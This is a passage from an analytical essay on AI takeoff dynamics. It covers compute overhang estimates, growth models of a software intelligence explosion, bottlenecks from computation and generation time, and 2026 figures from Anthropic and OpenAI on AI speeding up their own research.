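$$\frac{5 \times 10^{26}}{100 \times 86{,}400} \approx 5.8 \times 10^{19}$$

operations a second. Assume also that one running copy needs $10^{13}$ a second. Running a model takes about two operations per parameter for each token, so this would be enough for a model that uses 100 billion parameters at 50 tokens a second. The number of copies is

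$$\frac{5.8 \times 10^{19}}{10^{13}} = 5.8 \text{ million}$$

This assumes that every machine switches from training to running copies and works as efficiently as before. Counting the copies as workers also assumes that the model can do a person's job, and Epoch's trials on real work suggest that it can't yet.

The forum user devrandom published a similar calculation in *We are headed into an extreme compute overhang* in 2024. Meta had trained its 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 model on about 24,000 H100 chips. If each chip generates 2,000 tokens a second and each copy of the model uses 40, those chips could run 1.2 million copies. Meta was also training a 400-billion-parameter version. If speed falls in proportion to size, the same chips could run only about 210,000 copies of it.

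A model's size matters less if developers scale up training in proportion. Training takes about six operations per parameter for each token of data. If $P$ is the number of parameters, $D$ the number of training tokens, $T$ the length of the run in seconds and $s$ the tokens per second for each copy, then

$$N = \frac{6PD}{T \times 2Ps} = \frac{3D}{sT}$$

The model's size cancels out, so the number of copies depends on how much data the model learned from, how long training took and how fast each copy runs. The figure of 5.8 million seems too high, because a model with 100 billion parameters would have to train on about 830 trillion tokens to use $5 \times 10^{26}$ operations, roughly 55 times as many tokens as Llama 3. Models now generate some of their own training material by attempting problems, which may account for part of the difference. But if the model were ten times as large and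 trained on a tenth as many tokens, the machines could run only 580,000 copies.

Memory limits the number of copies even for the smaller model. Suppose the machines are H100s that average $4 \times 10^{14}$ operations a second. The run would need about 145,000 of them, so 5.8 million copies would mean 40 per chip. Each chip has 80 gigabytes of memory. If the model takes up 20 gigabytes and each copy's working session takes 10, only six copies fit on a chip, or 870,000 in total. The copies couldn't run much faster to make up for their smaller number, because reading six sessions 50 times a second takes 3 terabytes a second, close to the most an H100 can read.

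Long reasoning reduces the useful work further. If a copy writes nine tokens of private reasoning for every token of its answer, it needs ten times as much computation to produce the same amount of text. Companies also use their machines for other work. AI 2027's *Compute Forecast*, part of a detailed scenario for the next few years, projects that a leading company will run about a million superintelligent copies at 50 times human thinking speed on just 6 percent of its computation, with much more going to experiments, synthetic data, training and customers. Applying that 6 percent to the example gives the last row of the table.

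| Assumption added at each step | Copies, or the equivalent in output |
|---|---|
| Arithmetic is the only limit | 5.8 million |
| Each copy needs 10 gigabytes for its session | 870,000 |
| Nine in ten tokens are private reasoning | 87,000 |
| Only 6 percent of the machines are available | 5,200 |

The third adjustment is the most debatable, because people also think before they write. Five tokens of finished text a second is faster than anyone types, so one copy might do the work of several people. Milkweed's *Compute as People* avoids this problem by comparing what AI and people get done. It estimates that half an hour on an H100 replaces an hour of expert work on tasks models can already do. At that rate, 145,000 chips could do the work of 290,000 people.

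Even the 5,200 capable copies in the last row could be a large addition to the AI research workforce, since *Counting AGIs* puts the number of researchers behind current AI progress somewhere between thousands and tens of thousands. The copies might be less useful than 5,200 new people, because identical copies share blind spots. However, anything one copy learns through further training can be passed to all the others, which isn't possible with people.

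The most ambitious scenarios need much more hardware. Situational Awareness' *II. From AGI to Superintelligence* describes hundreds of millions of AIs automating AI research. At six copies per chip, even 100 million would need about 17 million H100s, and Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* estimates the world's stock at the equivalent of around 20 million. Smaller models or much better software could reduce the number of chips needed. *How many digital workers could OpenAI deploy?* (Denain, Ho and Sevilla, 2025) estimated that OpenAI alone could already deploy tens of millions of digital workers, but only on a narrow set of tasks.

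### Whether there is an overhang now

A compute overhang probably existed before OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. According to Second Thoughts' *From Compute Overhang to Compute Crunch* (2026), factories were already making close to 100 million graphics chips a year, mostly for games, and could easily switch to AI designs. Huge amounts of text and most office work were already digital. AI companies have been using up this spare potential since then.

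By the spring of 2026, computing power was already scarce. AI companies were tightening usage limits, and the rent for four-year-old H100s was rising steeply after a decline. Second Thoughts also cites a forecast that AI will use 69 percent of the world's memory-chip production in 2027. In Shulman and Sandberg's terms, this looks like the hardware-limited case, in which the first human-level AI runs on hardware that is already in heavy use.

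But owners can move busy machines to other work. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* estimates that OpenAI was using the equivalent of about 1.7 million H100s at the end of 2025. The training run in the example needs 145,000, so a laboratory of OpenAI's size could make that run nearly 12 times as large if it stopped all its other work. OpenAI's share was only about a tenth of the world's AI computation, and a company with a far more valuable AI could outbid other users for some of the rest, although their contracts would slow it down. Both cases fit the definition of overhang in AI Impacts' *Cruxes for overhang*, which is the extent to which leading laboratories could quickly make their systems more capable if they wanted to, especially by using more computation for training.

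Analysts can track that ratio. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates how much computation the largest developers use for research, training and serving customers. An overhang would be growing if a laboratory's total computation kept rising while its largest training run stayed the same size. Falling rental prices for chips during a long stall in AI progress would be another sign, and would fit the late, sharp scenario better. Neither sign would reveal an overhang created by a sudden insight. A sign of that would be a new method that matches the best existing models with, say, a hundredth of the computation, because existing chips could suddenly do far more.

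Once AI can do a new kind of work, testers can measure the overhang directly by recording how many chip-hours each task takes. Suppose a model completes a month-long research project for the first time. If the project takes 100,000 chip-hours, a laboratory with 1.7 million chips can complete at most about 12,000 such projects a month. If it takes 100 chip-hours, the limit is about 12 million, far more than the world's researchers could complete in a month.

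## Whether software gains can feed on themselves when hardware is fixed

Once AI can do research cheaply, a laboratory can use it to improve AI software. Better software lets the same chips run more AI researchers, which can improve the software further. The mathematician I. J. Good predicted in 1965 that machines able to design better machines would set off an "intelligence explosion". But improvements also get harder to find, so successive improvements could come faster or slower.

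Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), by Eth and Davidson, uses a simple example to show how progress could slow down or speed up. One AI researcher writes one paper a month, and two papers double the software's efficiency, so after two months the same chips can run two AI researchers. If the second doubling takes six papers and the third takes 18, the two researchers need three months and then four researchers need four and a half, so progress slows down. But if the second doubling takes only three papers, the two researchers finish in a month and a half. If the number of papers keeps rising by half each time, every doubling takes three quarters as long as the one before, and all of them together take eight months. Because the number of researchers doubles each time, progress speeds up only if the number of papers needed grows by less than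 a factor of two.

### The growth model

Economists describe the same contest with an equation that Charles Jones introduced in 1995. Applied to AI software, it is

$$\frac{dA}{dt} = \delta L^{\lambda} A^{1-\beta}$$

Here $A$ is the software's efficiency, $L$ is the amount of research labour and $\delta$ is a constant. The exponent $\lambda$ measures how much adding researchers speeds up progress. It is usually below 1 because researchers working at once duplicate some of each other's work. If $\lambda$ is 0.6, twice as many researchers make progress about 1.5 times as fast. The exponent $\beta$ measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. If $\beta$ is 0.5, then after efficiency doubles, the same researchers improve it at 71 percent of the earlier percentage rate.

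When AI does all the research, the amount of labour is the computation available multiplied by the efficiency of the software, so $L = CA$. Substituting this and dividing by $A$ gives the growth rate:

$$\frac{1}{A}\frac{dA}{dt} = \delta C^{\lambda} A^{\lambda-\beta}$$

With fixed hardware, $C$ is constant, so the growth rate changes only through $A^{\lambda-\beta}$. Better software raises the growth rate if $\lambda$ is larger than $\beta$ and lowers it if $\lambda$ is smaller. Each doubling of $A$ takes $2^{\beta-\lambda}$ times as long as the one before.

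Suppose $\lambda$ is 0.6 and $\beta$ is 0.5. Each doubling then takes about 7 percent less time than the last, and all the doublings together take about 15 times as long as the first. If $\beta$ is 0.75 instead, each doubling takes about 11 percent longer than the last. The table assumes the first doubling takes a month.

| Gain in efficiency | Months if $\beta$ = 0.5 | Months if $\beta$ = 0.6 | Months if $\beta$ = 0.75 |
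|---|---|---|---|
| About a thousandfold | 7.5 | 10 | 17 |
| About a millionfold | 11.2 | 20 | 64 |
| About a billionfold | 13.1 | 30 | 197 |

The difference between the outer columns starts out modest but becomes enormous. Even in the slowing case, the gain is about 270-fold in the first year, so a slowing loop could still change AI a great deal if it started fast enough.

Researchers summarise the two exponents with a single number, $r$, but they define it differently. Eth and Davidson define it as the number of times software doubles when cumulative research doubles. In this model that is $\lambda/\beta$, which gives 1.2 in the accelerating case and 0.8 in the slowing one. Forethought's *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) defines $r$ as $1+\lambda-\beta$, which gives 1.1 and 0.85. Under either definition, progress accelerates when $r$ is above 1, but other values are not interchangeable.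 Below, $r$ means $\lambda/\beta$.

### Estimating the returns to software research

People have been improving software for decades, so researchers can estimate $r$ before AI takes over the work. Suppose research labour grows at a steady rate $g_L$ and efficiency at a steady rate $g_A$. In Jones's equation, the growth rate of efficiency is proportional to $L^{\lambda}A^{-\beta}$, which stays constant only if $\lambda g_L = \beta g_A$. Therefore

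$$r = \frac{\lambda}{\beta} = \frac{g_A}{g_L}$$

If the number of researchers doubles every 18 months and efficiency doubles every 12, for example, $r$ is 1.5.

Eth and Davidson collected several estimates by Epoch AI. The estimate for image recognition was 1.4, with a range from 0.8 to 2.4. The central estimates for other areas were 0.8 for computer chess, 1.1 for linear programming (a method of finding the best plan under fixed constraints), 1.6 for reducing the practice data that game-playing AI needs, and 3.5 for programs that solve logic puzzles. Most of these are above 1, but none comes from language models, and they are based on the number of researchers, so they don't account for changes in researchers' ability.

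Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025), by Davidson and Houlden, starts from the figure for image recognition and adjusts it for a takeoff on fixed hardware.

| Adjustment | Estimate of $r$ afterward |
|---|---|
| Epoch's figure for image recognition | 1.4 |
| Efficient training also produces more capable AI | 2.8 |
| Developers improve models after initial training | 4 |
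| Computation for experiments stops growing | 3 |
| Researchers can no longer invent methods for ever larger hardware | 1.7 |
| Returns get worse before AI takes over the research | 1.2 |

For the fifth row, they compared two estimates of how quickly image recognition became more efficient. Epoch's method gave a doubling time of nine months, while OpenAI's, which held performance fixed, gave 16 months, so they multiplied $r$ by 9/16. Forethought's calculation for language models, based on experiments by Gundlach and colleagues, suggests a similar reduction.

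The other steps rest on less evidence. To get from 1.4 to 2.8, Davidson and Houlden assumed that doubling training efficiency is worth two doublings of the number of AI researchers. Small machine-learning experiments suggested 1.7 doublings, and studies of human productivity suggested 2.5. Using 1.7 and leaving everything else unchanged lowers the final estimate from 1.2 to 1.0, the point at which acceleration stops, while using 2.5 raises it to 1.5. They gave $r$ a range from 0.4 to 3.6 and estimated about a 60 percent chance that progress would accelerate at first.

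Davidson and Houlden's simulation begins when a company replaces each human researcher with 30 equally capable AIs that think 30 times as fast. Because research also needs experiments, research input in their model is $L^{\alpha}C^{1-\alpha}$, with $\alpha$ equal to 0.5 at the median. This changes the condition for acceleration to $\lambda\alpha > \beta$, so $r$ becomes $\lambda\alpha/\beta$. Thinking 30 times as fast multiplies the pace of progress by $30^{0.5}$, or 5.5. Having 30 times as many researchers multiplies it by only $30^{0.5 \times 0.6}$, or 2.8, because they get in each other's way. The combined effect is a factor of about 15, but they used a more cautious median of 8, partly because weaker AI would already have made some of the easier improvements.

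They found about a 60 percent chance that software would bring at least three years of AI progress, at recent rates, within one year, and about a 40 percent chance that it would do so within four months, which is clearly rapid takeoff. They put the chance of at least ten years of progress within one year at about 20 percent. They don't put much faith in the exact numbers, but think that progress 30 times as fast as today's would require a fundamentally new kind of AI.

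At their median values, acceleration contributes little. They assume that software has supplied half of recent AI progress, so matching three years of total progress through software alone takes six years' worth of software progress. At eight times the old pace, that takes nine months, even with no further acceleration. With $r$ at 1.2, each doubling of software takes about 3 percent less time than the last, so the pace doubles only once every 20 doublings. The one-time jump in speed when AI takes over the research matters more than whether $r$ is slightly above or below 1. A high $r$ becomes important for compressing ten years of progress into one.

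### Whether labour can replace computation

A laboratory with fixed hardware could have a thousand times as many researchers sharing the same machines. The multiplication of labour and computation in Davidson and Houlden's model implies that more labour always helps, however little computation each researcher has. Economists use a more general formula to drop that assumption:

$$R = \left(\tfrac{1}{2}L^{\rho} + \tfrac{1}{2}C^{\rho}\right)^{1/\rho}, \qquad \sigma = \frac{1}{1-\rho}$$

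Here $R$ is research input, and $\sigma$, the elasticity of substitution, measures how easily labour can replace computation. At $\sigma = 1$ the formula becomes $L^{0.5}C^{0.5}$. When $\sigma$ is below 1, labour and computation are complements, so a shortage of one limits how much the other can contribute. The table starts with equal amounts of both and increases only labour.

| Increase in labour | Research input if $\sigma$ = 0.5 | If $\sigma$ = 1 | If $\sigma$ = 2 |
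|---|---|---|---|
| 2 times | 1.3 times | 1.4 times | 1.5 times |
| 10 times | 1.8 times | 3.2 times | 4.3 times |
| 1,000 times | 2.0 times | 32 times | 266 times |

If $\sigma$ is 0.5, no amount of labour can more than double research input, so a software explosion on fixed hardware soon stalls. But this is hard to establish in advance, because doubling the labour produces almost the same result in all three cases, as the first row shows. Data from laboratories with ordinary ratios of staff to chips are therefore little help in predicting the effect of a thousandfold increase in labour.

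*Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) estimates $\sigma$ from data on four leading AI companies between 2014 and 2024. In the baseline model, labour and computation are strong substitutes, which would allow progress to accelerate on fixed hardware. In a second model, which accounts for the growing size of experiments on the most advanced systems, $\sigma$ is close to zero. Experiment size matters because a company with ten times as much computation can run no more experiments than before if each useful experiment is also ten times as large.

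Data from four companies over ten years are not enough to decide between these models, and the paper's figures for research computation and wages are imperfect. The result does show that the main question is how many experiments have to be nearly as large as the main training run. Evidence that methods like the Transformer became more valuable with scale supports the second model.

Eth and Davidson have several replies. More efficient software reduces the computation needed for an experiment of a given size, so a laboratory can run more experiments on the same chips. Researchers can also learn about large models from small ones, as OpenAI did when it predicted some properties of GPT-4 from models trained with less than a thousandth of the computation. AI researchers could check experiments for bugs before running them, stop unpromising ones early and study each result in more depth. Some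 improvements, such as better instructions or scaffolding, need few large experiments. These replies make it plausible that computation would limit AI researchers less than it limits human ones. But each can save only a limited amount of computation, because researchers who removed every bug and stopped every wasted run would still need results from the remaining experiments.

Surveys give more optimistic results. AI researchers interviewed for the AI 2027 scenario thought they would work about 40 percent more slowly with a tenth of the computation. If labour and computation combine multiplicatively, that answer implies an exponent of only 0.22 for computation and 0.78 for labour. However, the researchers were imagining a tenfold shortage, whereas Davidson and Houlden's simulation begins with 900 times as much labour and the same number of chips, which is far outside anyone's experience.

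Some research tasks may also remain too hard for AI. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) models research as a large set of complementary tasks, some of which only people can do. In this model, better technology gets more AI labour from each chip and shrinks the share of tasks that need people. For example, if all tasks matter equally and the elasticity between them is 0.5, unlimited AI labour on half of the tasks raises total research output at most fourfold, even after every human researcher moves to the other half. If only a tenth of the tasks need people, the limit is a hundredfold. Further efficiency gains don't raise either limit, but an AI able to do more kinds of task would. The model leaves out experiments, which need computation and so could separately limit research even after AI can do every task.

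### Harder ideas and the limits of software

The philosopher David Thorstad is sceptical for broader reasons. In *Against the singularity hypothesis* (2024), he argues that nearly all research gets harder over time because researchers make the easiest discoveries first. American regulators approved more than 40 new drugs per billion inflation-adjusted dollars of research in the 1950s but less than one in the 2000s. The productivity of semiconductor research fell eighteenfold between 1971 and 2014. Thorstad thinks replacing people with AI would not help, because the difficulty lies in the problems themselves.

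The growth model already includes this difficulty as $\beta$, so the dispute is about its size. The semiconductor example suggests high returns. At one doubling every two years, chips improved by about 21 doublings over those 43 years, while the research needed to sustain that pace rose eighteenfold, or just over four doublings. That makes $r$ about 5. Eth and Davidson cite similar estimates, in which the price of computation halved 5 to 7 times for each doubling of cumulative research spending. Better chips could not do the research or build the factories, so they did not set off an explosion. If they could have, falling research productivity alone would not have prevented one.

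Thorstad has a stronger argument about how long rapid growth can last. High returns at one point on a curve are little evidence of what returns will be after many more improvements. He cites a 1960 model that predicted an infinite world population by 2026, which went wrong in the same way as extrapolations of the world economy. Estimates of $r$ have the same weakness, because they describe software that people have already written.

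He also points out that one slow step can hold back a whole process. If engineers can speed up without limit the steps that take up nine tenths of an algorithm's running time, but can't speed up the rest, the algorithm runs at most ten times as fast. This makes a very long explosion less likely, but a tenfold increase in the pace of AI research would still be dramatic.

Another of his objections is that intelligence grows much more slowly than the resources behind it. The best chips had 3,500 transistors in 1972 and 114 billion in 2022, but it sounds absurd to say that computers became 33 million times as intelligent. The growth model avoids this difficulty by counting AI researchers rather than measuring their intelligence. It assumes only that twice as many equally good researchers make progress faster. It therefore describes an explosion in the amount of research labour, and doesn't predict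 how much more intelligent the resulting systems would be.

Software gains must have a limit, since no program could make a pocket calculator do an engineer's reasoning. To estimate that limit, Davidson and Houlden compared AI with the human brain. They put a person's lifetime of learning at $10^{24}$ operations and assumed that an AI able to automate research would take about $10^{28}$ to train, so matching the brain's efficiency would cut training compute by a factor of 10,000, give or take a factor of 100. They then listed ways to improve on the brain, one of which is to learn from more data per connection. A person takes in perhaps a billion pieces of data over 30 years but has about 100 trillion synapses, whereas under the Chinchilla recipe, a model would get about 20 pieces of data per connection. They guessed that this change alone could make learning between 10 and 100,000 times as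 efficient.

With several other guesses, they estimated a total distance of 6 to 16 powers of ten. Gains of that size would be much larger than anything on record. For comparison, Epoch found that the training efficiency of GPT-2 improved by two powers of ten in three years. The Chinchilla recipe describes artificial networks, and nobody knows whether it applies to brains.

The distance to the limit matters even if nobody gets near it, because returns probably worsen along the way. Davidson and Houlden assumed that $r$ falls by an equal amount with each doubling and reaches zero at the limit. If $r$ starts at 1.2, it drops below 1 after a sixth of the distance. With the limit 11 powers of ten away, which is their median estimate, acceleration ends after a gain of about 70-fold, although progress continues. If returns stayed high until close to the limit, the same starting $r$ would sustain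 acceleration through a far larger gain.

### Generation time

The growth equation treats every improvement as immediate. In practice, a laboratory has to find a better method and then, often, train a new model that can help with the next improvement. The time from one AI system to the improved successor it produces is the generation time. Initial training of a leading model can take months, so this delay could slow or prevent an explosion that the simple equation predicts.

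Eth and Davidson think laboratories could avoid much of the delay from long training runs. If efficiency improves thirtyfold, a laboratory could make its next run a third as long and still use ten times as much effective compute. It could also rely more on scaffolding and short periods of further training. When Davidson and Houlden required training to get faster along with software research, their results barely changed.

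*The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* examines what happens if generation time can't keep falling. Let $A_n$ be the AI's ability after $n$ generations, and let $T_n$ be the time the $n$th generation takes. Each generation adds an amount that depends on the current level:

$$A_{n+1} = A_n + f(A_n)$$

In the continuous equation, a growth rate that rises in proportion to $A$ gives a vertical asymptote, a date by which $A$ exceeds every finite level. The version with generations has no such date if each generation takes at least some fixed minimum time, because only a finite number of generations fit into any finite period and each adds a finite amount. Growth can still be very fast. If each generation adds $f(A) = A^2$ and $A$ starts at 2, the next values are 6, 42, 1,806 and about 3.3 million. At three months per generation, $A$ reaches the last of these in one year.

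To produce an asymptote, the sum of all the generation times must be finite, and the gains must add up to an unlimited total:

$$\sum_{n=1}^{\infty} T_n < \infty \qquad \text{and} \qquad \sum_{n=1}^{\infty} (A_{n+1}-A_n) = \infty$$

Generation time must therefore approach zero fast enough that the total time stays finite. If the first generation takes 12 months and each later one takes half as long as the one before, infinitely many fit into 24 months. If the $n$th generation takes $12/n$ months (12, 6, 4, 3 and so on), generation time also approaches zero, but the total grows without limit. Forethought's 2026 paper emphasises that the size of each gain hardly matters here. Adding the same small amount each time would be enough if generation time shrank quickly, but otherwise even very large gains would not be.

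Real generation times almost certainly have a minimum. This would stop efficiency from growing without limit in a finite time, but it would still allow a rapid takeoff. Suppose each generation doubles the software's efficiency, the first takes six months, and each later one takes 20 percent less time than the one before, down to a minimum of one month. Without the minimum, efficiency would grow without limit as month 30 approached. With it, generation time reaches one month after about 26 months, when efficiency has risen 512-fold. Efficiency then doubles every month until the software approaches its limits.

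Doubling time can be a misleading guide to the kind of growth under way because it depends on both how long a generation takes and how much it achieves. It can shrink toward zero while generation time stays the same. For example, a quantity that grew 10 percent in one month, 20 percent in the next, 30 percent in the third and so on would be about 310 times as large after a year, but it would not become infinite at any finite time. Forethought suggests that governments might require leading laboratories to report their generation times, especially for initial training and for reinforcement learning on tasks whose answers a computer can check.

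Even good measurements of growth over a limited range can't show what happens in the long run. Suppose the growth rate is proportional to $A^{0.1}$ in one scenario and to the logarithm of $A$ in another. As $A$ rises from a thousand to a million, the growth rate doubles in both, and if the two rates start equal, they never differ by more than about 6 percent. But in the continuous model, $A$ becomes infinite in finite time in the first scenario and not in the second. An estimate of $r$ slightly above 1 is some evidence of acceleration, but it is compatible with very different futures.

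A measure can also reach infinity without anything extraordinary happening. If an AI stops making mistakes on one kind of task, its average time between failures becomes infinite, while its accuracy only rises to 100 percent. METR's time horizon works somewhat like the time between failures. An infinite horizon would mean perfect reliability on the kinds of tasks in METR's collection, but the AI could still be worse than people at learning or inventing things.

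### Software, chip design and chip production

Even if the software feedback loop petered out, AI could still speed up its own progress by improving its hardware. Forethought's *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* (2025) compares three loops: AI writes better software, AI designs better chips, and AI-controlled robots build more chips. It gives rough odds that each loop alone would produce accelerating progress after full automation, and estimates how much each could multiply effective compute.

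| Loop | Main delay | Chance of acceleration | Room for improvement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software | about 3 months to train a new leading model | about 50 percent | about $10^{12}$ times |
| Chip design | many months to adapt factories and make new chips | about 65 percent | about $10^{6}$ times |
| Chip production | years to build new factories | about 80 percent | about $10^{5}$ times with energy captured on Earth |

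The feedback loops most likely to accelerate are the slowest to start. If robots could build everything needed for more robots and chip factories, doubling their number would double their output, and better designs would raise the returns further. Software research is not guaranteed such returns, but a laboratory can test a change to its scaffolding in days. AI is also likely to fully automate software research first, because laboratories control the work themselves and do it entirely on computers. Chip design is further from full automation, and robots that can run an entire supply chain are further still.

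If the software feedback loop is too weak, acceleration could still come later through chips, at first over years. Chip production might then come to double in months or less, because it is far from its physical limits.

Ordinary hardware growth can also keep a weak software loop going. Take the slowing case from earlier, with $\lambda$ at 0.6 and $\beta$ at 0.75, but let computation grow at a steady rate $g_C$. The growth rate of software settles where the help from new chips balances the increasing difficulty of research:

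$$g_A = \frac{\lambda}{\beta-\lambda}\,g_C = 4g_C$$

In this example $r$ is only 0.8, so software progress would gradually slow on fixed hardware. If computation kept growing, software efficiency would eventually double four times for each doubling of computation. If a laboratory's computation grew 2.6-fold a year, as the world's stock of AI chips did up to mid-2026, its software efficiency would eventually double about every two months. That steady pace is much faster than today's, but it requires that AI can do all the research and that experiments don't become the bottleneck.

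In a 2023 report for Open Philanthropy, Tom Davidson modeled software research, hardware research and rising investment together. He estimated how long it would take to get from AI that could readily automate 20 percent of cognitive tasks, weighted by economic value, to AI that could automate all of them. With his best guesses for the inputs, it would take about 12 years if AI did none of the work and five if AI gradually took over tasks in research and the wider economy. When he allowed for uncertainty in the inputs, the median fell to about three years, with a tenth of the simulations below ten months and another tenth above 12 years. He expected the step from there to AI far beyond human level to take less than a year, mainly because software research effort would rise more than tenfold.

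## Signs of acceleration inside AI research

Every model of a software takeoff depends on how much AI speeds up the research that improves it. Forecasters used to infer this from the history of human research, but in 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI published detailed internal figures. These figures bear on takeoff more directly than benchmark scores, which can rise because a laboratory bought more chips or hired more people. AI's own contribution to the research is the part of progress that can compound, because better AI can speed up the work of improving it further.

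The published figures measure four different things: activity (how much code researchers write or how many experiments they run), task speed (how quickly they finish a particular job), research output (how much useful work a researcher produces in a month), and the pace of progress (how fast the laboratory's AI improves). A large gain in one can leave the next almost unchanged. If a researcher spends two hours a day writing code and six on everything else, AI that makes the coding instantaneous raises her output by only a third. If her experiments then wait in a queue for chips, the laboratory's AI may improve no faster than before.

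### From lines of code to the pace of progress

Code is the easiest sign of acceleration to count. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (June 2026) reports that Claude wrote more than 80 percent of the code merged into the company's codebase in May 2026. The share was in the low single digits before Anthropic released its coding agent, Claude Code, in February 2025. The typical engineer also merged eight times as much code a day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. Anthropic warns that the eightfold increase almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity, because it measures the quantity of code rather than its quality.

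Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, worked out what eight times as much code would mean for research output. He assumed that researchers used to spend about half their time coding and that AI doesn't help with the other half. In the simplest version of his model,

$$U = M^{\beta} = 8^{0.5} \approx 2.8$$

where $M$ is the increase in code, $\beta$ is the share of time that went to coding and $U$ is the increase in each researcher's output.

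The estimated rise in output hardly depends on how well extra code can substitute for other research work. If it is a poor substitute, researchers with fast coding tools spend more of their time on other work. Eightfold growth in code then requires AI to have made each hour of coding about 23 times as productive, and output rises 2.75-fold. If code is a very good substitute, researchers spend nearly all their time coding, so a fourfold speedup is enough to produce the same growth in code, and output rises 3.07-fold.

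Kwa then used a rough formula from Ryan Greenblatt to get from output to the pace of progress:

$$P = U^{0.55} \times C^{0.45}$$

$P$ is the pace relative to what it was before, and $C$ is the increase in computation. The table holds computation fixed. Its last column adjusts for AI writing longer code than people do for the same purpose. In METR's first trial, programmers wrote roughly 1.8 times as many lines when they could use AI, although the estimate is very uncertain.

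| Increase | Counting every line equally | If AI code is 1.8 times as long |
|---|---|---|
| Code per person | 8 times | 4.4 times |
| Output per researcher | 2.8 times | 2.1 times |
| Pace of progress | 1.8 times | 1.5 times |

Some of the extra code may also be worth very little. Kwa's colleagues at METR have had AI build tools they would never have written by hand, such as a diagram of how a project's tasks depend on one another. But AI probably helps with more than code. If it also made the rest of the work 1.3 times as productive, output would rise 3.2-fold instead of 2.8-fold. Kwa's central estimate is about 2.5-fold.

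Anthropic's own finding is compatible with either column of the table. In its April 2026 system card for Claude Mythos Preview, the company judged that AI's contribution was well short of a sustained doubling of its overall pace of progress, and that the gains were mostly in engineering rather than research judgement. Anthropic hasn't published its method. By Greenblatt's formula, researchers would have to produce about 3.5 times as much to double the pace without more computation.

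The link between activity and output appears even weaker in the wider software industry. Demirer, Musolff and Yang found that AI raised coding activity by up to 180 percent but software releases by only 30 percent, without a corresponding rise in downloads, according to MIT Sloan's *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?* (2026). If Anthropic's output responded to code in the same way, eight times as much code would yield only about 1.7 times as much finished work. The comparison is loose, because researchers write a lot of code to run a single experiment and never release it.

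Some of the gain disappears because people have to check what AI writes. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports that human review has become the bottleneck at Anthropic. Claude now also reviews proposed changes, which could relieve the bottleneck. But when Anthropic tested this reviewer on old code, it would have caught only about a third of the bugs behind past incidents on Anthropic's website.

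### Tasks, delegation and judgement

Anthropic gives each new model some code that trains a small AI model, and asks it to make the code run as fast as possible without failing any correctness checks. In May 2025, Claude Opus 4 made it run about 3 times as fast on average. In April 2026, Mythos Preview made it run about 52 times as fast. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to make it run 4 times as fast.

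The 52-fold gain is in the speed of the finished program, so it doesn't mean that Claude does research 52 times as fast. Such gains also shrink inside a larger system, because the parts that AI hasn't improved take as long as before. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) describes this as one way AI progress could spurt and then stall. Progress can also stall at the hardware's limit. If a program already uses half of what a chip can do, rewriting it can at most double its speed.

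Choosing what to work on is harder to test. Anthropic found 129 moments in real research sessions when a researcher had taken a wrong turn, showed Claude the work up to that point, and asked what it would do next. A separate copy of Claude, which could see how the session ended, judged whether the model or the researcher had the better idea. Claude Opus 4.5, the best model in November 2025, won 51 percent of the time, and Mythos Preview won 64 percent.

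A score above 50 percent doesn't show that Claude has better judgement than Anthropic's staff, because Anthropic chose moments when the person had gone wrong. The improvement between models is more informative, but with 129 cases, chance alone could move either score by about eight points. None of the evaluations that models designed for METR were useful, which is less encouraging about the models' judgement.

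Anthropic's R&D Automation Index, published in September 2026, covers far more of the company's work. Raj explains in *AI is now building AI* that the index uses a scale from Epoch AI that runs from AL0, where AI plays no part, to AL5, where it works with no human involvement. At AL3, AI does large pieces of the work under close direction. At AL4, it "leads", meaning it completes most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises. Claude led less than 1 percent of Anthropic's AI research and development in February and 26 percent in August. More than 90 percent was at AL3 or above, and none was at AL5.

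Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* reports that Anthropic built the index from internal records, including Slack messages. Anthropic's own models rated the work. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* reports that Anthropic acknowledges the risk of using AI to evaluate AI-generated work, and that laboratories have no standard method for such measurements.

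Claude's share of the work also doesn't directly measure the gain in speed. If Claude did 26 percent of the work with no human time and the rest took as long as before, the staff would get through 1.35 times as much. The true gain could be smaller, because people still supervise, or larger, because Claude helps with most of the rest too. The jump from under 1 to 26 percent may also overstate how much Claude improved. If many kinds of task were just short of AL4 in February, a modest improvement could have brought them all to that level at once. Two readings are too few to extrapolate from. A straight line through them reaches 51 percent in February 2027, while an S-shaped curve reaches about 92 percent.

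OpenAI claimed in September 2026 that it had built an "automated research intern". OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) defines this as a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. By mid-August, OpenAI's research agents were running for 3.1 eight-hour workdays for every workday of human labour, up from less than one before June. An eight-hour run counts as a full workday even if the agent fails. The ratio measures how much work OpenAI hands to agents, not how many researchers they could replace, as eWeek's *OpenAI's AI Research Intern Is Here* points out.

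When agents successfully completed tasks that would take a person four to eight hours, more than half of those tasks still needed someone to step in at least once. OpenAI sorted its agents' work using Epoch AI's list of research tasks and found that high-level planning was still a tiny part of that work.

OpenAI reports that agents' success rates generally rose between January and July, but Ramez Naam, in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* (2026), read OpenAI's results on real research tasks as flat. Success rates alone don't show how much more useful the agents have become, because researchers choose which tasks to delegate. If they delegate harder tasks as agents improve, the success rate can stay level while the agents contribute more. OpenAI doesn't expect the overall pace of progress to rise as fast as its figures for agent use, code and experiments.

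### Whether the feedback is strong enough

A laboratory's progress could speed up a great deal while people still do some of the research. One criticism in METR's (2026) review of Anthropic's February 2026 risk report was that the company had overlooked substantial acceleration before full automation.

Cunningham and colleagues instead ask whether acceleration could sustain itself without any growth in staff or computation. Their condition can be written as

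$$F = r \times u \times k > 1$$

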